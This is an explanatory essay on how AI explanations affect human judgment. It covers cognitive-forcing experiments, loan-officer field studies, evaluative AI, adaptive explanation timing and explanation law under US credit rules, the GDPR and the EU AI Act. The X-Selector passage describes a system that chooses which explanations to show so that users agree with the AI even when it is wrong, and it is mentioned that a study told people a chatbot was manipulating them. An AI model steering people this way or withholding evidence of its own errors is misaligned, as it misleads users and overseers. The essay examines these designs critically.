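One way to make people reason is to withhold the conclusion. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people pictures and descriptions of two meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact about food. Each fact came up in three different questions: a test, a question with some form of help, and another test.

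Three experiments tested different forms of AI help. In the first, a simulated AI gave participants a recommendation and an explanation such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". In the second, participants chose first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' cognitive forcing designs. In the third, they saw only the explanation and had to work out which meal it favoured. Every experiment also included questions without AI help. After answering these, participants were told whether they were right, either with or without the explanation.

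The scores below measure how much people improved on their first test result, as a fraction of the most they could have improved. Someone who improved from 60% to 74% would score 0.35.

| Help from the AI | Improvement with the help | Improvement on the later test | Later test after "right" or "wrong" only | Later test after "right" or "wrong" with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
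| Own choice first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while they had it, but only people who got the explanation alone learned significantly more than they did from hearing "right" or "wrong". The result held when Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants.

The failure of the second design is surprising. Because the AI was always right, seeing its recommendation after choosing in effect told people whether they were right, and the explanation was the same one that taught people so much when it came as feedback. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback on their own answer more carefully than optional advice, or may accept or reject the recommendation without thinking about the reason. If so, asking people to decide first protects them from bad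 advice by making them rely on what they already know, not by making them study the explanation.

The extra reasoning can't have taken long. In the first experiment, the median participant finished all 24 questions and the forms in six minutes, and it is easy to get from "avocados are a significant source of fat" to the meal with the avocado. A loan officer would have much more to consider. She might have to weigh an applicant's debts, at 55% of his income, against his eight years with one employer. Some explanations, such as a feature attribution that adds 14 points of risk for debt, would also make the system's recommendation fairly clear anyway.

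Gajos and Mamykina's most important caveat is that they don't know how people would respond to a wrong explanation. An officer who isn't shown a rating can't copy it. But if the explanation lists a paid debt as open, she may reach the same wrong answer as the system and trust it more because she worked it out herself.

### Putting the explanation as a question

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had an AI turn its explanations into questions. Their 204 participants judged whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. Some got no feedback, some got an explanation of why the reasoning was or wasn't valid, and some got a question that led towards the same point.

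Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* reproduces an example in which an AI responds to the argument that, because one British equality bill failed, government action can't bring about equality of opportunity. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill shows that other government actions would fail too.

People who got questions were significantly better at spotting flawed statements than people who got explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* appears to describe the same study, though it gives the number of participants as 210, and adds that the questions made people more eager to check other sources. But people rarely open sources, so saying they want to check is weak evidence that they would.

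Danry and colleagues emphasise a gain in spotting *flawed* statements, which general suspicion could also produce. The AI was always right in this experiment too, and its questions were leading. "Does it follow?" suggests the answer "no". The participants had to put the last step into words themselves, but the system had already found the flaw and pointed to it. If a mistaken system asked a loan officer whether someone who has been in his job for eight months can really count on keeping it, the question would probably lead her to the wrong conclusion just as easily. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

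### Leaving part of the explanation out

More recent experiments have included wrong advice. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments in which people received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation. The partial explanation was meant to make them work out the rest. In the first experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts.

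People were less likely to follow wrong suggestions when given a partial explanation than when given none. Full explanations worked even better, so making people complete the explanation themselves had no advantage over giving them all of it.

A simple model shows why it might not. Suppose that a partial explanation contains a share k of the steps, and that the system's error is equally likely to be in any step. Let v be the chance that the user notices an error she can see, and w the chance that she finds one in the part she has to work out. Then:

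share of errors caught = k × v + (1 − k) × w

With a full explanation (k = 1), people who notice half of the visible errors catch 50% of all errors. With half the steps removed, they may read the rest more carefully and notice 60% of the errors there. But if they find only 20% of the errors in the missing half, they catch 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% overall. To do better than with the full explanation, they would have to find more than 40% of the errors in the missing half. With no explanation, they would catch 20%. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the order the two studies found.

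Both tasks suited full explanations, because anyone can add up the lengths of a route or check a spelling. The full explanation made checking easier, as it did with Vasconcelos and colleagues' highlighted mazes. Leaving parts out might help more when an explanation is persuasive but hard to check, like the rationales for rejecting innovation proposals, though these experiments didn't test that.

People also have to put up with the extra work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, cites earlier research that too much interruption can increase mental strain, worsen performance and reduce trust. A bank officer who handled 60 files a day would spend an hour a day on a prompt that took one minute per file.

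### Loan officers and an algorithm that contradicts itself

The strongest evidence from real work comes from *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu, Hongchang Wang and Yingjie Zhang. Human evaluators first decided on loan applications by themselves, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons.

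The researchers varied whether evaluators in this study could see the algorithm's main reasons, not whether they were encouraged to question its recommendations. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* says the loan officers decided better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations. But when asked in that article how he encouraged disagreement, Lu explains that some evaluators could see the reasons and others couldn't. All the evaluators made their own decision first, so the experiment can't show how much that step contributed.

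The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. This is unusual, since people in most of the online experiments did worse than the AI. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research, showing the algorithm's reasons increased the benefit of working together when evaluators had rich information but reduced it when they had limited information. Perhaps evaluators with rich information could compare the reasons with other facts, while the others had nothing to compare them with and found them persuasive.

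Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate, that the evaluators' improvement came from a fairly small number of corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. "Self-contradiction", when the algorithm's own reasons didn't fit together, helped evaluators disagree at the right time. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing mostly factors in his favour. An evaluator who tries to explain that recommendation to herself will fail, which shows her that it may be wrong. This is the contradiction step from the learning research, and it resembles the blue line in the maze experiment, which made an error visible.

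A related 2025 paper by Lu and Zhang looks more closely at what the evaluators may have been doing. Lu's summary says they were "actively rethinking" a case when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanation. They connected features the machine had highlighted with others they had overlooked, which sometimes showed that the machine was wrong. Their involvement then lowered the default rate compared with the machine's decisions alone. Nobody had told the evaluators to do this, so a good explanation alongside detailed case information may prompt some self-explanation without any special design.

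Lu and other colleagues tested actual encouragement in a separate field experiment with small loans, in a paper that is still under review. They told evaluators that the evaluator was the main authority and the AI had a supporting role. Evaluators who received this message processed information more deeply, used the recommendations more selectively and felt more responsible. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* reports in its summary that decisions did not suffer, but does not claim that they improved. This suggests that more careful thinking doesn't always lead to better decisions.

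### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that explainable AI had taken the wrong approach. A system that gives a recommendation and then justifies it leaves the user to accept or reject the system's conclusion. Miller proposed that the user should name the possibilities she is considering and the system should give the evidence for and against each, without recommending any. He called this *evaluative AI*.

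One way to build it is to calculate a weight for each fact:

weight of a fact = log₂(how common it is among defaulters ÷ how common it is among people who repay)

A positive weight counts towards default and a negative one against it. Suppose the officer asks whether an applicant will default, and 20% of similar applicants do, so the odds are 1 to 4. High existing debt is three times as common among defaulters as among people who repay, so its weight is about +1.6. Eight years with one employer is half as common among defaulters, so its weight is −1. If the two facts are independent within each group, together they multiply the odds by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the chance of default rises to about 27%.

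The officer knows that he paid off the debt, so she can leave it out of the calculation. The odds of default are then 0.5 to 4, a chance of about 11%. She couldn't make this correction if she saw only a "high risk" rating.

Miller's design should help with the one-sided testing described under "Do people look for the information that would reveal an error?". Even if the officer asks only about the possibility she favours, she also gets the evidence against it. An experiment that Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston published in 1984 supports this. People judged research on the death penalty less one-sidedly when asked to consider what they would have thought of the same study if it had found the opposite. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did not have that effect.

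The officer still has to name the right possibility, which is easy when a borrower will either repay or default. A doctor choosing between two diseases when the patient has a third may learn that the evidence for both is weak, but not what to look for instead. The system could suggest possibilities, but the more it narrows them down, the closer it comes to making a recommendation.

Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 by having people judge house prices using evidence for and against each price range. These participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong output than people who got a recommendation with an explanation or an explanation alone. But they also rejected slightly more good advice than people who got recommendations. The results are encouraging, and unlike Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, the study included mistakes by the system. However, house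 prices are an easy test, because most people have some idea of what makes a house expensive.

It seems to matter that the system doesn't argue for its own conclusion. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that predicted what the user would probably choose and explained why the AI's choice was better. These could improve people's own skills, but people followed the AI's wrong suggestions about as often as with ordinary one-sided explanations, even when they had made their own choice first. The researchers suspect that an explanation aimed directly at the user's choice is persuasive enough to cancel out the protection of deciding first.

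### Who benefits, and for how long

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, seem to gain more from explanations. When Gajos and Mamykina's participants got the explanation alone, the half who scored higher on this trait had a learning score of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the other half. The two halves did not differ significantly when they got feedback instead. The lower half still appears to have learned something from the explanation, since feedback alone produced scores of only about 0.14 in the original experiment. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people with a high need for cognition also benefited more from explanations.

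Professional work may be similar. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of cognitive forcing all failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. If a bank introduced prompts for everyone, they might therefore mostly help the officers who already tend to think things through, although the evidence for such a gap in Buçinca and colleagues' data was shaky.

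How long the benefit lasts depends on whether people gain knowledge or a habit. Someone who has worked out that avocados are fatty can use that fact later without the AI. Gajos and Mamykina tested for this kind of learning, but only within minutes, and they did not check what people remembered after that.

Help that does the reasoning for people can leave them worse off. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed suspicious claims with an AI in sessions over four weeks. They were about 21 percentage points more accurate with its help. But by the fourth week, their unaided judgments of new items straight after a session had become 15.3 points less accurate, mainly because they missed more fake ones. The researchers think that participants may have stopped scrutinising claims themselves once they trusted the AI to do it. Their unaided judgments before each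 session didn't change significantly, so they may have become temporarily less vigilant rather than less skilled. The AI supplied the arguments, so the result is a reason for caution about dialogue in general, but it doesn't show that self-explanation has the same effect.

The best evidence for a lasting habit comes from the classroom. In 1995, Katerine Bielaczyc, Peter Pirolli and Ann Brown trained students to explain material to themselves and monitor their own understanding. The students then did better than an untrained group at learning programming. But they had been taught a method and the reasons for using it, which is much more than a text box under a loan rating provides. None of the experiments with decision aids removed the prompt and then measured whether people kept questioning the system. Even with the prompt in place, an officer who has to type a reason 60 times a day may soon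 type "high debt" without looking at the file. The spacecraft students were similarly inattentive when they opened the right readings but failed to take them in.

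## Should explanations be shown by default or offered on request?

For decisions that matter, the best policy is probably to show a short explanation by default and offer more detail on request. Nobody seems to have tested all the options against each other, so the case for this policy rests mainly on how much work each option leaves to the user. US credit rules lean towards giving people reasons automatically, while European rules mostly require people to ask.

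### Four policies

A user who gets explanations only on request has to notice that she needs one, ask for it, ask the right question and use the answer. The other three policies relieve her of some of these steps:

| Policy | What the user no longer has to do | What she still has to do | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show everything | Notice the need and ask | Find the relevant item on the page and use it | Reading time on every file |
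| Show a short explanation, with detail on request | Notice, ask and choose a question, for whatever the short version covers | Use it, and take all four steps for anything else | The short version may leave out what matters |
| Let the system choose the moment | Notice and ask, when the system judges that she needs an explanation | Use it, and take all four steps the rest of the time | No explanation when the system is confidently wrong |
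| Leave everything to the user | Nothing | All four steps | Many errors go unquestioned |

If the system also chooses *which* explanation to show, the user doesn't have to ask the right question either, but the system can then steer her.

A loan officer with 60 files a day would spend two hours a day reading explanations if the full set for each file took two minutes to read. Showing a single line that took ten seconds per file would reduce this to ten minutes.

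In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants rated complete explanations above every other type on every measure, although their preferences varied with the situation. For example, when a system predicted that they would arrive 20 minutes late, they liked an explanation that compared last night's snow with an ordinary day. But a high rating may not mean that an explanation improves judgment. The explanations that Dhaliwal's participants found more useful were not the ones associated with better judgments.

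A short default explanation can save time and also help users notice when the system's data conflicts with what they know. Suppose the screen shows "High risk, mainly because of a debt of 12,000 (credit record of 3 March)". An officer who knows that the applicant paid off the debt in May will see the conflict without looking for it, and can then open the record. In Gregor and Benbasat's terms, the conflict is an anomaly that prompts her to request an explanation. "High risk, based on financial history" takes almost as long to read but wouldn't reveal the conflict.

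The designer therefore has to find out which items expose errors, for example by reviewing ratings that turned out to be wrong. The policy still fails for errors that the chosen line doesn't cover, such as failing to account for a guarantor.

### When the system picks the moment

Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, compared explanations that were always on screen with explanations whose timing the system controlled. Their 44 participants watched 30-second videos filmed from one person's point of view and imagined being that person. After each video, a simulated smartwatch recommended a digital action, such as opening a music playlist, and they accepted or dismissed it.

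Everyone tried four versions, with ten recommendations in each. One had no explanation, one had a paragraph of text, and one had four short items with icons, giving the wearer's apparent goal, activity, location and the object in use. The fourth, adaptive version showed the same four items automatically when the system's confidence was low, and only at the press of a button when it was high.

The table compares each version against giving no explanation. Some figures are calculated from the published differences between versions, and the times are presumably in seconds.

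| Version | Extra time to decide | Change in acceptance (percentage points) | Change in satisfaction with the recommendation (7-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraph, always shown | 4.6 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Four items, always shown | 1.9 | +6.8 | +0.7 |
| Four items, adaptive | 2.7 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

The adaptive version put less on the screen than the version that always showed the four items, but people were no faster with it and significantly less satisfied. In interviews, 30 of the 44 people complained about the extra effort, such as pressing another button, although 28 wanted more control over how much explanation they saw.

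The study didn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell which version led to better decisions. The extra acceptance with the always-on items may even be a bad sign, because the system had low confidence in half of its recommendations. Wang and colleagues suspect that the icons gave people less time to overthink, and warn that the added trust may be superficial. Well-timed explanations should make people accept fewer low-confidence recommendations, but the published averages combine these with the confident ones, so they don't show whether that happened.

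Everything depends on the trigger. Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 make a recommendation and state its confidence, c₀. They then had it answer the same question five more times with more randomness, which gave five more confidence levels, cᵢ. They also measured how similar each new answer was to the first, sᵢ. The final score was:

confidence = average of [(c₀ + cᵢ) ÷ 2 × sᵢ]

If the model is 0.9 confident every time but the new answers have a similarity of only 0.5 to the first, the score falls to 0.45. Over 27 videos, this score correlated at 0.56 with human judgments of whether the recommendation was right. The model's stated confidence alone correlated at 0.17, which could easily be chance. Checking for consistency therefore helps a lot, but if the model makes the same mistake six times with 0.9 confidence, the score is still 0.9 and no explanation appears.

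Showing explanations only for low-confidence ratings can be worthwhile even if it misses some errors. Suppose an officer without explanations would follow 50 wrong ratings in 1,000. The system explains its 100 least confident ratings, which include 30 of those 50, and reading an explanation gives her a 50% chance of correcting a wrong rating. She corrects 15 ratings by reading 100 explanations. If the system explained all 1,000 ratings and she read every explanation as carefully, she would correct 25. Showing every explanation therefore corrects more errors only if she carefully reads more than 60% of the explanations for wrong ratings, which seems optimistic.

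The other 20 wrong ratings come without an explanation, and the officer may learn to take a missing explanation as a sign that the rating is right. If that makes her follow 4 wrong ratings she would otherwise have caught, the gain falls from 15 to 11. This is a real danger in lending. In He and colleagues' experiment, the AI was highly confident in two of its three wrong predictions about loan applicants, so a confidence-based trigger would have missed both. A bank could also show explanations for a random sample of confident ratings, which would at least help it find out how often they are wrong.

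### Explanations after a surprise

The system could instead explain itself when a result differs from what it had led the user to expect. The University Network's *When Do We Want AI to Explain Itself?* describes an experiment that tested this on 227 single adults in the US, using a fictitious dating site. The site told them that it normally found five "Top Picks" for each user, then showed them two, five or ten. Those who got two or ten also saw a message acknowledging the difference. They could ask for more information about how the site produced the results.

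People who got the promised five tended to trust the site and felt little need to know how it worked. A brief explanation was enough to increase trust among those who got ten. Those who got only two wanted a more detailed explanation before they would trust it.

This suggests that the length of an explanation should depend on how disappointing the result is. An applicant who gets a better loan than the bank advertised may need one sentence, while one who is refused needs much more. A trigger for longer explanations is also easy to build, because the system has a record of what the user was promised.

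But the experiment measured trust, and more trust is an improvement only if the site's matches are good. The surprise also concerned the number of matches, which anyone can count. A user who expects five matches and gets five has no such surprise to prompt her to ask for an explanation, even if the matches are unsuitable.

The timing of a message may matter less than whether it identifies the problem. The notice that worked in the *AI Watchdog* experiment told people that the chatbot was manipulating them. When low confidence triggers an explanation, the user still has to work out what is wrong, if anything is.

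### When the system picks the explanation

In *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) built X-Selector, a system that chooses the content of explanations. Participants started with three million virtual yen and traded one company's shares for 60 simulated days. Each day they entered an order, saw an AI's forecast with some explanations, and then entered a final order. The forecast gave the chances that the price would rise by more than 2%, fall by more than 2% or do neither.

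Nine explanations were available each day. For each of the three outcomes, there was a heatmap of the price chart and two sentences by a language model arguing that this outcome would occur. This made 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. X-Selector used data from earlier participants to predict how each combination would change the person's order. A separate part of the system worked out the trade that the AI favoured, which participants never saw. X-Selector then showed the combination that minimised:

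|predicted order by the user − order favoured by the AI|

Fukuchi and Yamada compared X-Selector with showing all nine explanations and with showing only those for the most likely outcome. When the AI's forecasts were right 75% of the time, people with X-Selector finished with the most money. When the forecasts were right only 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three outcomes, people who saw all nine explanations did best, and people with X-Selector did about as well as those who saw only the explanations for the most likely outcome.

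These results are suggestive at most. Only 39 people used X-Selector in one scenario and 35 in the other, and the paper reports no significance tests. Each scenario covered a single stretch of one company's share price, and the one with the accurate AI used the stretch in which the AI had done best. Still, it makes sense that seeing arguments for every outcome would help most when the AI is unreliable. That approach is close to Miller's proposal that a system should give evidence for and against each possibility.

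The more serious problem is that X-Selector minimises how far the user is from agreeing with the AI, regardless of whether the AI is right. If a bank used the same rule, the system would leave out the most useful item in the file, a credit record showing that the applicant had paid off his debt, because it would move the officer away from the mistaken "high risk" rating. The system might also learn to leave out race, because Chan's participants were more likely to treat borrowers equally after an explanation showed that race and gender had been factors.

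Fukuchi and Yamada call their approach a form of libertarian paternalism, which means guiding people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. With the unreliable AI, X-Selector did not bring people's trades closer to the AI's. Fukuchi and Yamada think this may be because people judged for themselves whether the AI was reliable. That would be reassuring, but people who ignored the guidance didn't make more money. X-Selector's predictions also had a correlation of only 0.43 with what people did, and a system that predicted them better might be much harder to resist.

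A safer rule would select the item most likely to change the user's mind if the output is wrong. The bank could also list everything the system left out, one click away, so that an officer or auditor could check the selection. It should test any selector on cases where the system is wrong, because a selector that only increases agreement with the system will look excellent whenever the system is right.

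### What the law shows and what it makes people ask for

Laws on explanation mostly give rights to the person affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant, rather than to the loan officer who makes it. The applicant can contest the decision, and she is often better placed to spot a mistake because she knows, for example, that she has paid off a debt recorded as unpaid.

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, report that the US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to list the key factors that lowered a consumer's score, and that lenders must give a "reason code" to borrowers they refuse. Applicants receive this explanation by default, when they most need it. It is also short, and the official commentary on the US credit rules advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

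Even the US rules allow some explanations to be given only on request. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant can either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relies more on requests. Companies have to tell people in advance that they make automated decisions and give some general information about the logic. A person who wants to know how a decision about her was made has to use her right of access under Article 15.

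The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what that right includes in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually known as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month (CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*) because of an automated credit assessment. The company that produced the assessment has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If it claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it has to give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

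The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment suggests that it may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation would tell the applicant what to change, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that the company's data about her was wrong.

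The case also shows that getting an explanation on request can take much more time and effort than clicking a "Why?" button. A person whose request is refused may need a lawyer, and the Austrian court waited three years for an answer to the questions it referred in February 2022.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds another right to an explanation on request. It covers people subject to a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, this right applies even when a human was involved, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR is limited to solely automated decisions. A loan applicant whose file went through a loan officer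 could therefore have a stronger claim under Article 86 than under the GDPR.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect before December 2027. Article 113 of the *EU AI Act* originally set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus regulation, which postponed many duties for high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date did not change, except for provisions with specific dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the same date for everything not already in force or postponed.

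The adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it is not in the postponed sections.

A bank could still raise two objections. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. The amended Article 111 also exempts the operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless the design changes significantly from then on. (For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

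The second objection looks stronger. If courts accept it, a bank that keeps an old rating system largely unchanged may not owe explanations under Article 86 even after December 2027. Until a court settles the matter, an applicant refused in autumn 2026 has a firmer claim under the GDPR than under Article 86, if the decision was automated in the sense the GDPR requires.

### How many people ask

Figures for access to personal records give a rough idea of how often people use rights like these. In 2012 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that roughly one in five consumers obtained a copy of their credit report each year. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, nearly a fifth of people in the EU said they had used their right of access to personal data.

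Neither figure counts requests to explain an automated decision, and both are shares of people, not of decisions. People may also have a good reason to ask for their credit report, such as an upcoming mortgage application.

Whether one in five is enough depends on who asks. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, about 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to get them worse terms on a loan. The system would work well if those people were all among the fifth who looked, but people can't easily know that their report contains an error until they see it.

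Automatic notices reach more people but usually contain less. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants. If 200 ask for a detailed explanation and 80% of them spot the error from it, 160 people find out. If every applicant instead gets a short notice and 600 read it, only about 27% of those readers need to spot the error for the same number to find out. The bank can also do both, sending everyone the notice and giving detailed explanations on request.

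### The case against mandatory explanations

The best-known critics of mandatory disclosure are the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who made their case in a 2011 article and in the 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They argue that disclosure rarely works, because lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it properly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it. Disclosures also compete with each other, since a person who might read one carefully can't read the hundreds she receives in a year. Lawmakers keep adding disclosures because they cost the government little and hardly anyone objects, and these can take the place of rules that would protect people better.

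Much of this applies to AI explanations. A bank could bury four useful reasons in six pages of boilerplate, and a regulator might accept the notice instead of checking whether the ratings are accurate.

However, some of the most striking evidence that people rarely read disclosures comes from disclosures offered on request. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked about 48,000 visitors to online software shops and reported in 2014 that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, which generally required clicking a link. This is a reason to doubt that links and buttons will inform people, but it is weaker evidence against printing a short reason in a refusal letter.

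People are also probably more likely to read a refusal letter than a licence agreement. The letter concerns the applicant's own file, arrives when she has just been refused something she wanted, and gives her something specific to dispute.

Another reply, which the law professor Richard Craswell made in 2013, is that a disclosure can change what companies do even if few customers read it. A lender that has to write down its reasons may stop using ones that it would be embarrassed to admit. In a 2019 meta-analysis, food labelling was associated with a fall of about 64% in the trans fats that manufacturers put in food. But such effects can be illusory. One study credited Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades with a 20% drop in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Daniel Ho and colleagues later showed that an earlier salmonella outbreak in southern California had probably produced the apparent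 improvement.

Mohammadi and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on people ignoring explanations. In their mathematical model, two companies sell a product that uses AI, such as a loan. Each company chooses how much explanation to give, then the product's quality, then its price. Customers differ in how much they value quality and in the kind of explanation they prefer. A policymaker sets a level of explanation, which can be compulsory or optional.

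In the model, requiring companies to give explanations often makes society better off, but requiring *full* explanations can leave both companies and customers worse off. Making explanations optional sometimes works just as well as requiring them. If companies can offer different amounts of explanation, they can appeal to different customers and avoid a price war. Explanations also make the product more attractive, which lets companies charge more for it. Companies therefore have some reason to offer explanations even when no law requires them.

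The model is a useful warning against assuming that more explanation must be better, and the warning applies even when explanations cost nothing to provide, as Mohammadi and colleagues assume. But in the model, an explanation is a feature that customers enjoy, like a more comfortable car seat. Customers in the model can also observe the product's quality, which may include the AI's accuracy, whereas loan applicants usually can't. An applicant needs an explanation largely because she doesn't know whether the lender's system got her file right, so the model leaves out most of what she could gain from one.
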